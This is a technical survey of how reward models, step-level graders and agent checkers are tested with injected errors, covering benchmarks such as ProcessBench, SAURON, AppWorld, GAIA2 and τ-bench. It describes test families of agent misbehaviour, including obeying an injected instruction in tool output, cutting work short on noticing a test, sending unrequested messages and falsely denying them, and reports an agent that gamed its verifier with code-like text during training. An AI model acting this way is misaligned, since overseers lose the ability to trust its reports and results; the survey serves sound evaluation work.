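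| Model | Instructions | Facts | Ties | Maths | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 61.9 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 62.8 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 73.1 |

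The newer Skywork model gained 11 points on average and 24 on precise instructions, so the 2024 scores don't show what a good reward model can do now. Uneven results are still common. For example, QRM-Gemma averaged 76.7 but scored only 37.2 on precise instructions, not far above chance.

"Ties" covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Much like the comparison with rewordings, it checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.1, "violet" 2.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 2.2. The order is right, but the model loses marks because the two correct answers differ by 0.6 while "brown" is only 0.3 below "violet".

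*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests the newer Skywork family with a method that needs very little preparation. The researchers started with pairs of answers that the model had ordered correctly. They then gave the better answer a warning that the text might be harmful, or gave the worse one a sentence calling the text helpful and safe, and counted how often the order reversed. They did the same with paraphrases. Because all the pairs start in the correct order, every reversal counts against the model, and pairs with tiny margins will reverse after almost any edit. A tester who uses this method should also add a neutral sentence of the same length and subtract the reversals it causes.

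### Models that score each step

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward model's score for step *t* as the estimated probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the solution up to that point. It warns that such a model may reward steps that merely look plausible.

In the bus problem used earlier, the correct answer is $600, and one corrupted version has 98 pupils in step 2 where there should be 96. A process reward model might score the two versions like this (the numbers are made up):

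| | Original | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Step 2 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Step 4 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Step 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Product of all steps | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Lowest step | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The scores for step 1 should be identical, because the model has received the same text in both cases. If they differ, something is wrong with the test set-up. The score should fall at step 2. Whether it should stay low in steps 3 to 5 depends on how the tester has chosen to score steps that follow correctly from a mistake. These later scores matter in practice because a system has to combine the scores for all the steps. The margin between the two cases is 0.62 if the system multiplies the scores and 0.60 if it takes the lowest, but only 0.07 if it takes the last. A tester should therefore measure the combined score as well as the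 drop at step 2.

Multiplying step scores can penalize a correct solution for being long. Ten correct steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.60, while four steps at 0.95 and one doubtful step at 0.75 give 0.61. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions after changes that should not affect correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to added steps, while Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to changes of position. The model with the best accuracy on unaltered solutions could do worse than others on the altered ones.

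Another version of the bus problem has 94 pupils in step 2 but still reaches $600. The right score for that step depends on how the process reward model was trained. Math-Shepherd labelled each step by how often a language model that continued from it reached the right final answer. By that standard the step with 94 is good, because continuing from it leads to $600. A tester who counts a high score for it as a missed error is measuring a flaw in the labels, which retraining on more of the same labels will not fix.

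Solutions that reach a correct final answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics find the first error in solutions by 12 open-weight models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest set, Omni-MATH. Up to five experts reviewed each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same answer.

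The resulting 3,400 cases include natural errors. A model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that never reports an error scores zero.

| Model | Grade-school maths | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
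| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the existing process reward models generalised badly to hard problems. That is probably right, since the model they trained on human labels generalised much better. But part of Skywork's drop in performance may come from the cut-off the researchers needed to turn its scores into verdicts, because they chose the one that worked best on the grade-school problems.

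Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, used inserted errors instead. GPT-4o altered correct solutions to create 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps. People checked a tenth of the items and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct. The researchers report accuracy separately for right and wrong steps, which makes it possible to work out net detection:

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps detected | Net detection |
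|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 8 points |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted | 89.0% | 49.8% | 39 points |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41 points |

The first two, both process reward models, accepted nearly everything. Some of the process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, detected late errors better than early ones, while the prompted commercial models detected errors about equally well wherever they occurred.

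The benchmark's main score combines two F1 scores, one for right steps and one for wrong ones. On this measure Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 68.2, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 66.8, so newer process reward models no longer trail every prompted model of that period. The Qwen model scored 78.6 on false statements made with confidence, 60.3 on missing conditions and 50.4 on redundant steps. The last figure is a weak measure of error detection, because a redundant step is still true and a model that estimates correctness should accept it.

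Skywork-PRM-7B came within two points of GPT-4o on these inserted errors but trailed it by 20 points on the natural ones. The two benchmarks use different scoring and problems of different difficulty, so the figures alone don't show that inserted errors are easier for Skywork-PRM-7B.

### Changing the question

A tester can also make a correct solution wrong by changing the question. The solution text stays the same, so no difference in style or length can reveal the error. The tester still has to confirm that the old solution no longer answers the new question. In the bus problem, for example, raising the number of teachers from 9 to 10 would leave the cost at $600.

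Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, compared several such changes on process and outcome reward models for maths. They replaced the numbers in the question, paired solutions with the wrong questions, or deleted the question. Deleting the question moved the scores least, and changing its numbers generally moved them most.

They also measured the effect on *best-of-n selection*, in which the upstream model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets.

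| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Normal selection | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

When Xu and colleagues deleted the question, selection kept 70% to 80% of its benefit. They conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. Their other results complicate this. Using the wrong question eliminated the benefit for the Llama model, which wouldn't happen if the models ignored the question. A worked solution also tends to repeat much of the question, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. And there is no correct score for an answer to a missing question, so a high score isn't an error in the way that it is when the answer is paired with the wrong question.

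*Reward Under Attack* (2026) repeated these changes on two process reward models and added harmless rewrites for comparison. The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Reordering | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question deleted | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
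| Wrong question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Invented content | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Consistent with the older finding, deleting the question affects the Qwen model much less than supplying the wrong one. The two changes affect the Skywork model, which belongs to a family that Xu and colleagues also tested, equally. So not all reward models are insensitive to a missing question.

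Both models respond far more to changed numbers than to rephrasing, as a tester would hope. Invented content lowers the Skywork model's score by 0.15 on average, three times the standard deviation for rephrasing, but the effect varies so much between cases that the average is a poor summary. If the score changes followed a bell curve, about three in ten of the solutions with invented content would have scored higher than the originals.

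### How selection finds the weakest family

Average accuracy can easily hide an error family that a reward model handles badly. Suppose a model orders 98% of pairs correctly in each of nine error families but only 20% in the tenth, which consists of invented sources. Its average accuracy is about 90%, even though it usually scores an answer with an invented source above one without.

Now suppose that 2% of the upstream model's answers contain an invented source and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that these always outscore the rest. Best-of-*n* selection returns one whenever at least one of the *n* answers contains the error:

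$$P(\text{selected answer has the error}) = 1 - 0.98^n$$

| Answers sampled | Chance that the selected answer has the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

If the error had no effect on the score, the chance would stay at 2% for any *n*, and if the error lowered the score, the chance would fall as *n* grew. The direction of the margin in each family therefore matters more than the overall accuracy. Because selection takes the highest score, a family with the same average score as correct answers but a wider spread will also be selected too often when *n* is large.

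In ordinary use, average accuracy can still be a good guide to which reward model to choose. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the results correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on their benchmark. The correlation with results after training was much weaker, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models for the original RewardBench. Song and colleagues found almost no relation between their step-level scores and best-of-8 results, but all seven models in that comparison solved between 72.7% and 75.1% of the problems, so there was little difference to predict.

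A correlation of 0.87 shows that better-scoring models tend to select better answers. Any of these models could still give higher scores to a particular family of errors, since 16 ordinary samples may seldom contain one. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar point about step-level tests, which measure how well a model locates errors and ranks solutions but not how it handles solutions constructed to maximise its score. The paper examines what an indexed archive of many different failures adds to such tests.

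A tester who already has corrupted outputs can check for the problem directly by placing each one among 15 correct answers to the same prompt and recording how often the corrupted output gets the highest score. If the error made no difference, the corrupted output would win one time in 16, or about 6%. Selection will favour a family that wins much more often than that, whatever the model's average accuracy. The tester can reuse the same 15 correct answers for every family, so each new corrupted output requires only one more call to the reward model.

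## Testing the checkers of agents and multi-step pipelines

A reward model scores a text, but an agent's checker has to judge a run, and the evidence for that is in three places. The *reply* is what the agent tells the user at the end. The *trace* records each tool call and what the tool returned. The *state* is what exists when the agent stops, such as files, bookings and sent messages. If a school asks an agent to book buses for a trip, the reply may list three buses while the booking system has only two.

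A tester can edit a recorded run and test the checker on it without running the agent again. The tester can also inject an error while the agent is working and observe what follows.

### Editing recorded runs

Sanayei and colleagues published the most detailed test of the first kind in October 2026 with their judge SAURON. They made 637 pairs, 49 in each of 13 error families, from recorded episodes in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests such as "audit my subscriptions" in a simulated set of personal accounts. Each pair has a faulty version and a clean control from the same episode, and the judge marks one criterion for each version.

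| Family | Faulty version | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped call | A successful call and its result are missing | Both are present |
| Flipped error | A tool returns an error instead of a success | The success remains |
| Reordering | A call comes after the final reply | The call stays in its place |
| Invented claim | The reply claims an action the agent never took | The reply claims an action in the trace |
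| Test awareness | The agent says it cut the work short because the run looked like a test | No such statement |
| Prompt injection | A tool's output contains an overriding instruction, and the agent obeys | No such instruction |
| Specification gaming | The result exists, but the action that produced it is missing | The action is present |
| Unauthorized action | The agent sends something outside that nobody requested | No such message |
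| False denial | The reply denies sending anything outside, but the trace shows a message | The same denial, with no message |
| Mismatched criterion | The criterion demands the opposite of what the user asked | The original criterion |
| State mismatch | A stored value differs from the reported one | The values agree |
| Silent write failure | A value that a tool reported is missing from the state | The value is there |
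| Blameless failure | An outside service fails after the agent calls it | The service works |

Twelve of the families come from a published taxonomy of agent failures, and the researchers added reordering themselves. The mismatched criterion keeps the run the same but changes the question, much as a tester of reward models can pair a correct solution with a different question.

The researchers discarded episodes in which the right verdict would be unclear. When they edited a tool call, they checked that its original result contained no sign of failure, because a tool can report success and still return an error message. In the state, they changed only distinctive values that appeared exactly once, and checked that the replacement value appeared nowhere else. Before inserting an unauthorized message, they checked that nothing in the user's request could be read as permission to send it.

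Some controls match their faulty versions more closely than others. In the false-denial family, both replies contain the same added sentence, so its presence doesn't reveal which reply is faulty. In the test-awareness family, only the faulty version contains added text, so a judge that flagged any odd remark would score well.

All the edits leave the rest of the run unchanged, so when an edit turns a successful call's result into an error, the agent carries on as though the call had worked. An agent that ignores error messages would behave this way, but a real agent might have tried again.

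### Access to the evidence and comparison of the evidence

The researchers ran five judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on the pairs. They ran two of the judges again with the full trace added to their input.

| Judge | Evidence besides the reply | Detection | False alarms | Net detection | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 97% | 2% | 0.95 | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, full trace | Trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 | $0.26 |
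| Gandalf, full trace | State and trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 78% | 42% | 0.36 | $0.07 |
| Gandalf | State | 52% | 43% | 0.09 | $0.67 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 58% | 50% | 0.08 | $0.24 |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 | $0.02 |

Adding the trace raised Gandalf's net detection by 0.58 and Autorubric's by 0.88, so much of the original gap came from missing evidence. The remaining gap is largest where the state conflicts with the trace:

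| Net detection | State mismatch | Silent write failure |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf, full trace | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric, full trace | −0.94 | −0.20 |

Sanayei and colleagues conclude that a judge can have all the evidence and still fail to compare one part with another. Autorubric's scores don't support this, because it had no access to the state. In these two families the edit changes only the state, so Autorubric should have received the same input for both versions of a pair. It would then reject both versions equally often, for a net detection of about zero, but it scored −0.94. The likely cause is missing verdicts, which count against a judge on both versions. If the inputs were identical, a score of −0.94 means that Autorubric returned no usable verdict on about 94% of the items. That would be reasonable, since it was asked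 to compare two records and was given only one.

Gandalf is the better example. It had the trace and tools for inspecting the state, yet it scored below zero in both families. Missing verdicts may have contributed here too. Gandalf was also at a disadvantage because it and the other judges ran with their standard instructions, while SAURON's instructions require it to check the trace against the state and provide a special form for reporting conflicts, which must cite both sides. Gandalf might have done much better with one added sentence instructing it to compare the two, but nobody tried this.

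The researchers did test SAURON with other parts removed, on a mixed set of 860 verdicts. Its F1 score fell by 0.15 without the trace, but by only 0.03 without the separate step that checks each claim against its source. So the trace mattered more than the separate check, at least with a model this strong.

The 0.95 calls for some caution because the same team built the judge and the test. The team developed SAURON on separate episodes and fixed its instructions before running the test, which prevents tuning to individual items. But SAURON was designed with conflicts between state and trace in mind, and two of the test's families consist of such conflicts. However, the team also chose to add reordering, SAURON's worst family, where it scored 0.69 and Autorubric with the full trace scored 1.00. The test covers only one agent, one kind of task and one underlying model, although SAURON also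 led on a public collection of real agent failures.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Most of the 13 families concern whether the agent did what it was supposed to do, but a correct run must also leave everything else alone. Software engineers call the requested result the *postcondition* and the requirement that nothing else changes the *frame condition*. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the two benchmarks enforce both.

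AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent must request payment from the coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the solution's last call, which sent one coworker the same request twice, and the benchmark's tests still passed the run. The tests match each new request to an expected share by looking up the recipient, so the duplicate matches the same entry as the original, and no test counts the requests.

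When the last write was repeated in 48 tasks, the tests still passed 39. Six of these passes were real errors, in three versions of the dinner task and three of a task that adds songs to a queue. In the other 33, the repeated call added no record, so there may have been nothing to catch. Counting passes alone would therefore have overstated the number of errors supported by the evidence.

Adding one assertion to each affected template, requiring the right number of new records, was enough to reject all six duplicates and pass the six correct runs. The updated tests also passed all 13 older agent runs that the original tests had accepted. One of those runs had started playing music that nobody had asked for. The new assertion didn't catch this because it counts songs in the queue and doesn't check for other side effects.

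The tests were much better at enforcing the postcondition. Across AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software, they rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work. In the nine that passed, Abrich had left out a form field whose default was already the requested value, so the omission didn't change the result. The tests also rejected all 118 runs that correctly did a nearly identical task instead of the requested one, such as one with a different amount or recipient.

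This contrast may exaggerate the difference. Abrich read the benchmarks' code before writing the edits and knew where to look. Abrich also runs a company that makes tools for checking the effects of automated actions. But the duplicate payment request is easy to verify, and agents do make this kind of mistake. Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same call. All 29 failed, so none gained an undeserved pass. Nine of them failed at least partly because their tasks' tests do count requests.

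The gap would affect training even if agents never looked for it. Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests alone, so a run with the duplicate earns the same maximum reward as a correct run. Training would not discourage an agent from resending a request whenever the first response is slow.

### Reference actions and an unforeseen exploit

One way to catch duplicates is to check the actions themselves. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, describe a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, where each task comes with a minimal list of the actions that solve it. The verifier ignores anything the agent merely reads and compares everything it writes with the list:

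- The agent must have called each writing tool the same number of times as the reference solution.
- Identifiers, such as the email being answered, must match exactly. A language model compares free text, such as the body of a message.
- An action may not come before the actions it depends on.
- If the task sets a time, the action must fall within a window around it.

A duplicate payment request would fail the count in the first rule. But the verifier also rejects some harmless alternatives. If the reference solution sends a message through the Chats app, an agent that uses the Messages app fails, so the task must make clear which app the user wants.

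Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the reference actions in ways they knew would either preserve or destroy correctness, then comparing its verdicts with the expected ones. They found such tests useful for quick development but warned that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors".

The verifier also served as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit it. In search tasks, where the agent writes only its answer to the user, it learned to fill that answer with increasingly complicated text that looked like program code. In the published example, the agent should have named the contact with whom the user had the most appointments. Instead, it sent a long set of nested conditions for counting appointments, with no name in it, and the language model that compared the text accepted it. Adding a general check of the answer's style stopped this.

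The paper doesn't say whether the tests with altered reference actions came before or after this discovery, so we can't conclude that they missed the exploit. But a tester who alters a correct answer will naturally try a wrong or missing name, and is unlikely to think of a page of template code. Once someone has found such an answer, testers can add it to the test as a new error family.

Froger and colleagues also had people label 450 runs by agents using various models. The verifier matched the human labels on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A plain language-model judge that received all the actions and rules in one prompt matched the labels on only 72%, and nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. The 99% is strong evidence that the verifier is reliable when it accepts runs by ordinary agents, but little evidence about an agent that has trained against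 it, which will produce a different mix of errors.

### Graders that work alone and fail in place

A checker can be correct as a piece of code and still give wrong verdicts because of how the surrounding system uses it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a case in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Its grading function works like this:

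1. It computes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database, carries out the reference solution and computes a second fingerprint.
3. It compares the two and returns the result.

The function returns the right result but never restores the agent's database. The benchmark's own software reads the result only once, so its scores are unaffected. Chen's software graded each episode again after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the function compared the reference solution with itself. As a result, an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check.

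Chen corrected the scores by replaying every recorded tool call on a clean database. Of 4,320 episodes, the number that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had ranked first with 98.0% before the correction, dropped 34 points to third place. Qwen3.7-Plus dropped 25 points but moved from second to first, although its lead over the new second place is too small to be conclusive.

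Two easy tests would have revealed the problem. One is to grade the same finished run twice and require the same verdict and the same database both times. The other is to grade a run in which the agent did nothing. Both tests need to run in the software that produces the scores, because the grading function passes any test that checks only the value returned by a single call.

Chen then planted defects in the grader itself to measure how well such tests catch them. Each of the 21 altered graders was tried in the shop, the airline and an artificial domain. In 57 of the 63 combinations, a probe could show that the altered grader behaved differently from the original, and the tests caught 54 of those 57. All three misses involved the same alteration, which makes the grader hide its own internal errors. The test for this alteration only works if an error occurs, and when none did, it recorded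 itself as "not applicable". The tests couldn't be used on a second benchmark because its logs didn't contain enough to reconstruct the correct final state.

WorkArena has a different timing problem. Its form evaluator compares the fields that the task mentions and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any other field. The script records a change by setting a flag, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich called the evaluator once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. Another 48 planned pairs produced no valid comparison. In 27 of them, WorkArena assigned a new serial number to each task object, which made the configuration checks fail. In the other 21, the edited run encountered a hidden, read-only or disabled field.

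Calling the evaluator after every field helped, but how much it helped depended on the type of the extra field and when the run filled it. The evaluator caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first, and in all four that filled a drop-down menu last. It missed all eight that filled a text field or a link to another record last. A browser reports changes to a drop-down menu at once, but reports changes to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. Abrich thinks the cursor left the last field only when the run clicked the submit button, so the flag appeared and vanished in the same moment. A copy of the evaluator that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

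Sometimes the simulated tools are at fault. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared what benchmark tools are supposed to do with what they actually do. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's records, every attempt to write a record returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code writes the record. The benchmark's paper explains this simplification, but the agent is never told, and the grader uses the message as evidence. The score therefore measures whether the agent sent the right request. A tester could not set up a silent write failure here, because the record is also missing in the clean control.

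The same study found a defect in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One tool adds data to a phone line, and its description requires the line to be active, but the code that checks this is disabled. On 1,120 runs that Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed around the defect, the evaluator rewarded adding data to a suspended line and failed the same run after they repaired the tool. A tester should therefore confirm that the tools change the state as described in the clean run before corrupting any state.

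### Injecting errors while the pipeline runs

To find out whether an agent would notice an error and recover, the tester has to inject the error between two components while they are running, because editing a finished recording can't show this. The component that receives the error acts as a checker, even if nobody designed it as one.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) put a thin layer of code between an agent and its tools. The agent had five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or finding out how many years ago somebody discovered gravity. The layer could make a tool unreachable, slow or unresponsive, or change its answer. A *subtle* change moved a number by a small amount or altered one character of a text. A *garbled* answer was obviously wrong but still had the right type. Each kind of fault had 45 runs, covering the five tasks with three models and three repetitions.

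| Fault | Correct answer | Silently wrong answer | Timed out | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tool | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled answer | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Subtle change | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| No response | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

These counts come from the paper's table; its text gives 26 silently wrong answers after subtle changes instead of 24. Either way, subtle changes led to a silently wrong answer in more than half the runs, compared with 7 of 45 runs for garbled answers. Iannillo suggests that agents recognise an absurd answer, ignore the tool and solve the task themselves.

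The correct answers are harder to interpret. In all 15 runs where the agent answered correctly despite an unresponsive tool, the agent had never called the tool. The tasks are so easy that a model can do most of them without help, so these runs don't show how an agent handles a tool that hangs. Some of the 20 correct answers after a subtle change may have the same explanation. Others may come from equivalent edits, since changing one letter in an encyclopedia article about Newton seldom alters the dates of his life. The agents may therefore notice subtle errors less often than 20 times in 45. The models tested (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) are also long out of date.

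Multi-agent systems have more places to inject errors because the agents pass work to each other in ordinary language. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 kinds of fault and three ways of introducing them without changing the system's code. A tester can alter the prompt that sets an agent's role or task, rewrite a message after an agent has produced it, or interfere with delivery, for example by sending the same message three times.

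In one example, a user wants a silk scarf, and the injector changes the order to wool socks. The shop returns an error because it can't find any wool socks. A robust system rechecks the user's request, detects the mismatch and orders the silk scarf. A fragile one infers that the user might accept wool, orders a wool scarf and reports success. A test that only recorded whether the agents reacted to the error would have given the fragile system credit, because it did react.

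Another example shows how easily an injected fault can be open to dispute. The user asks for a program that gives a 10% discount on orders over $100, and the injector adds that the discount must not exceed $5. Jia and colleagues treat these instructions as contradictory and count it as a failure if the agents write the program without asking. The program in their example calculates 10% and caps it at $5, which is a common way to read such an offer, even though every qualifying order would get exactly $5 off. Asking the user would be better, but there is a good case for accepting this program.

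According to Jia and colleagues, designs in which agents review and return each other's work neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused a linear sequence of agents to fail. Stronger models handled faults in meaning better, but a corrupted prompt misled them more easily because they followed it more strictly.

Changing an agent's role also resembles mutation testing of the workflow. The tester alters the workflow, for example by removing the reviewer or telling it to trust everything the programmer sends, and then runs the usual tests. If they still pass, they don't depend on the reviewer doing its job. In an ordinary program, one failed test is enough to show that the tests detect the change. Agents vary from run to run, so the tester has to run both versions many times. If the original workflow fails one run in ten, a single failure of the altered one is only weak evidence that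 the tests detected the change.

### Masking, propagation and delay

An injected error may never reach the final result. Suppose an agent prepares the school trip. It looks up how many pupils are ill, works out how many people will travel, books the buses and orders a packed lunch for each pupil. The correct figures are 12 pupils ill and 96 travelling, which makes 105 people with the teachers, in three 35-seat buses. The tester changes the tool's answer.

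| Ill pupils reported | People | Buses booked | Lunches ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 105 | 3 | 96 |
| 14 | 103 | 3 | 94 |
| 10 | 107 | 4 | 98 |

When the tool reports 14, rounding up to a whole bus hides the error in the booking (*masking*), but the same error spreads to the lunch order and leaves two children without lunch (*propagation*). A checker that examines only the booking should accept it, but one that examines the lunch order should reject it.

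Masking also changes what a tester should count. Imagine 100 runs with an injected error (the numbers are made up):

| What happened to the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never called the tool | 15 |
| A later step masked the error | 25 |
| The final result was wrong and the checker rejected it | 45 |
| The final result was wrong and the checker accepted it | 15 |

The checker received 60 wrong results and rejected 45, a detection rate of 75%. Dividing 45 by all 100 runs would give 45%, but this would count the checker's acceptance of 40 correct results as failures. The pipeline let 15 wrong results through, so it handled 85% of the errors, though this was partly luck because rounding hid 40 of them. If the school hired minibuses with eight seats, rounding would hide fewer errors and more would reach the checker. A tester should publish the whole table, because all three percentages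 can be useful and none can be calculated from another.

To decide whether an error was masked, the tester needs to know what the run would have produced without it. Running the agent again once is not enough, since two clean runs may differ by chance. The tester can replay the recorded steps up to the point of injection, so that both runs start from the same place, and repeat the clean run several times to see how much it varies.

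Even a detected error can do harm if the checker finds it late. If the agent looks up the ill pupils in step 2 and orders the lunches in step 5, a rejection after step 8 is correct but comes too late to stop the order. So the test should record the *detection delay*, which is the number of steps or the time between the injection and the rejection. It should also record how many errors the checker caught before the first irreversible action. Gaia2 keeps the delay short in multi-turn tasks by running its verifier after each turn and stopping the run at the first failure.

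Checking more often is slow and expensive. SAURON averaged 30 seconds and $0.21 per item, and a typical run in the collection it was tested on had about 20 tool calls. At those rates, checking one criterion after each call would take around ten minutes and cost $4, though the early checks would cover less text. Frequent checks can also raise false alarms, because the buses are not booked yet after step 2 and a checker may treat unfinished work as a failure. The clean controls for a test of frequent checking should therefore include correct runs cut off partway.

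All this makes a test inside the pipeline slow and hard to interpret, and it may deliver few wrong results to the checker. Giving corrupted outputs directly to the checker takes fewer resources and lets the tester choose exactly how many of each kind it receives. But the direct test would have missed the τ-bench database that nobody restored and the WorkArena flag that disappeared with the page. The tester can connect the two tests by saving exactly what the checker receives during each pipeline run. When the checker accepts a wrong result, the tester can look for evidence of the error in the saved input. If the evidence is missing, for instance because something shortened the trace, the pipeline needs repair. If it is there, the tester can submit the same input to the checker on its own several times to find out whether the miss was due to chance.

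## Whether results on injected errors hold for real errors and in training

A judge that catches nearly every injected error may do worse on the errors an agent makes by itself, or once a model has trained against it. Software engineers faced a version of the problem with injected errors long before language models existed, when they began simulating faulty components by corrupting data at the interface.

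### How bugs reach an interface

Moraes, Barbosa and colleagues (2006), in *Injection Of Faults At Component Interfaces And Inside The Component Code*, compared two ways of simulating a faulty component in Java and C applications: corrupting the parameters passed at its interface, and editing its code to imitate common programming errors. The two methods affected the system differently. This difference matters a great deal for predicting how the system will cope with a real bug, but little for finding weaknesses, since an input that crashes a program exposes a weakness however unlikely the input is.

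One remedy is to find out which errors bugs send through the interface, and then inject those. Lanzaro and colleagues tried this on three software libraries, and Natella and colleagues on ten programs for tasks such as path-finding, video compression and reading XML. The larger study worked like this:

1. The researchers ran each program without a fault. After every call to the component, they recorded all the data that the rest of the program could reach.
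2. They put one bug into the component's source code, such as a missing function call or a missing condition. The 12 kinds of bug and their proportions came from records of bugs that developers had fixed in released software.
3. They ran the program again on the same input and made the same recording.
4. They compared the two recordings call by call. Any difference was an interface error.

About a third of the bugs produced an interface error, or 55.6% of the bugs that had a visible effect. Among the runs with corrupted data, an error signal or both, 45.8% had only corrupted data, 38.2% had only a signal, and 16.0% had both. Lanzaro and colleagues had found that error codes almost always came with corrupted data. The results probably differ because Natella and colleagues also counted crashes as signals, and a component that crashes often returns no data.

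Most of the corrupted values were integers. They were usually close to the right value or had turned into a special value such as 0 or 1, and small offsets formed the largest group overall. Few errors were classified as bit flips, which many older tools inject, partly because the researchers put each error in only one class and checked for offsets first. They counted anything within 1,000 of the right integer as an offset. Flipping one of an integer's ten lowest bits changes it by at most 512, so they would have counted that as an offset too. A single bug also often corrupted many values at once, sometimes megabytes of them, which flipping one bit does not imitate.

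The bugs in both studies were also artificial, because few collections of real bugs suit this kind of experiment. Lanzaro and colleagues cite some reassuring evidence from a small safety-critical program, in which 12 real bugs caused errors that overlapped with those caused by 24 artificial bugs.

The same procedure applies to language models, though these percentages don't. A tester can collect the upstream model's wrong answers, correct each one with the smallest possible change, and record how far off the numbers were, how many places needed correcting, and whether the model had expressed doubt. If most wrong totals are within a few percent of the right ones, injecting random numbers will probably make the checker look more accurate than it is. If the model usually repeats a wrong total in its summary, the injected error should appear there too.

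Someone has to make these corrections by hand. Automatically comparing two runs of a language model won't isolate the error, because even two correct answers may have hardly a sentence in common. Natella and colleagues could treat every difference as an error only because they had removed all other variation between runs.

### Planted and natural failures of one agent

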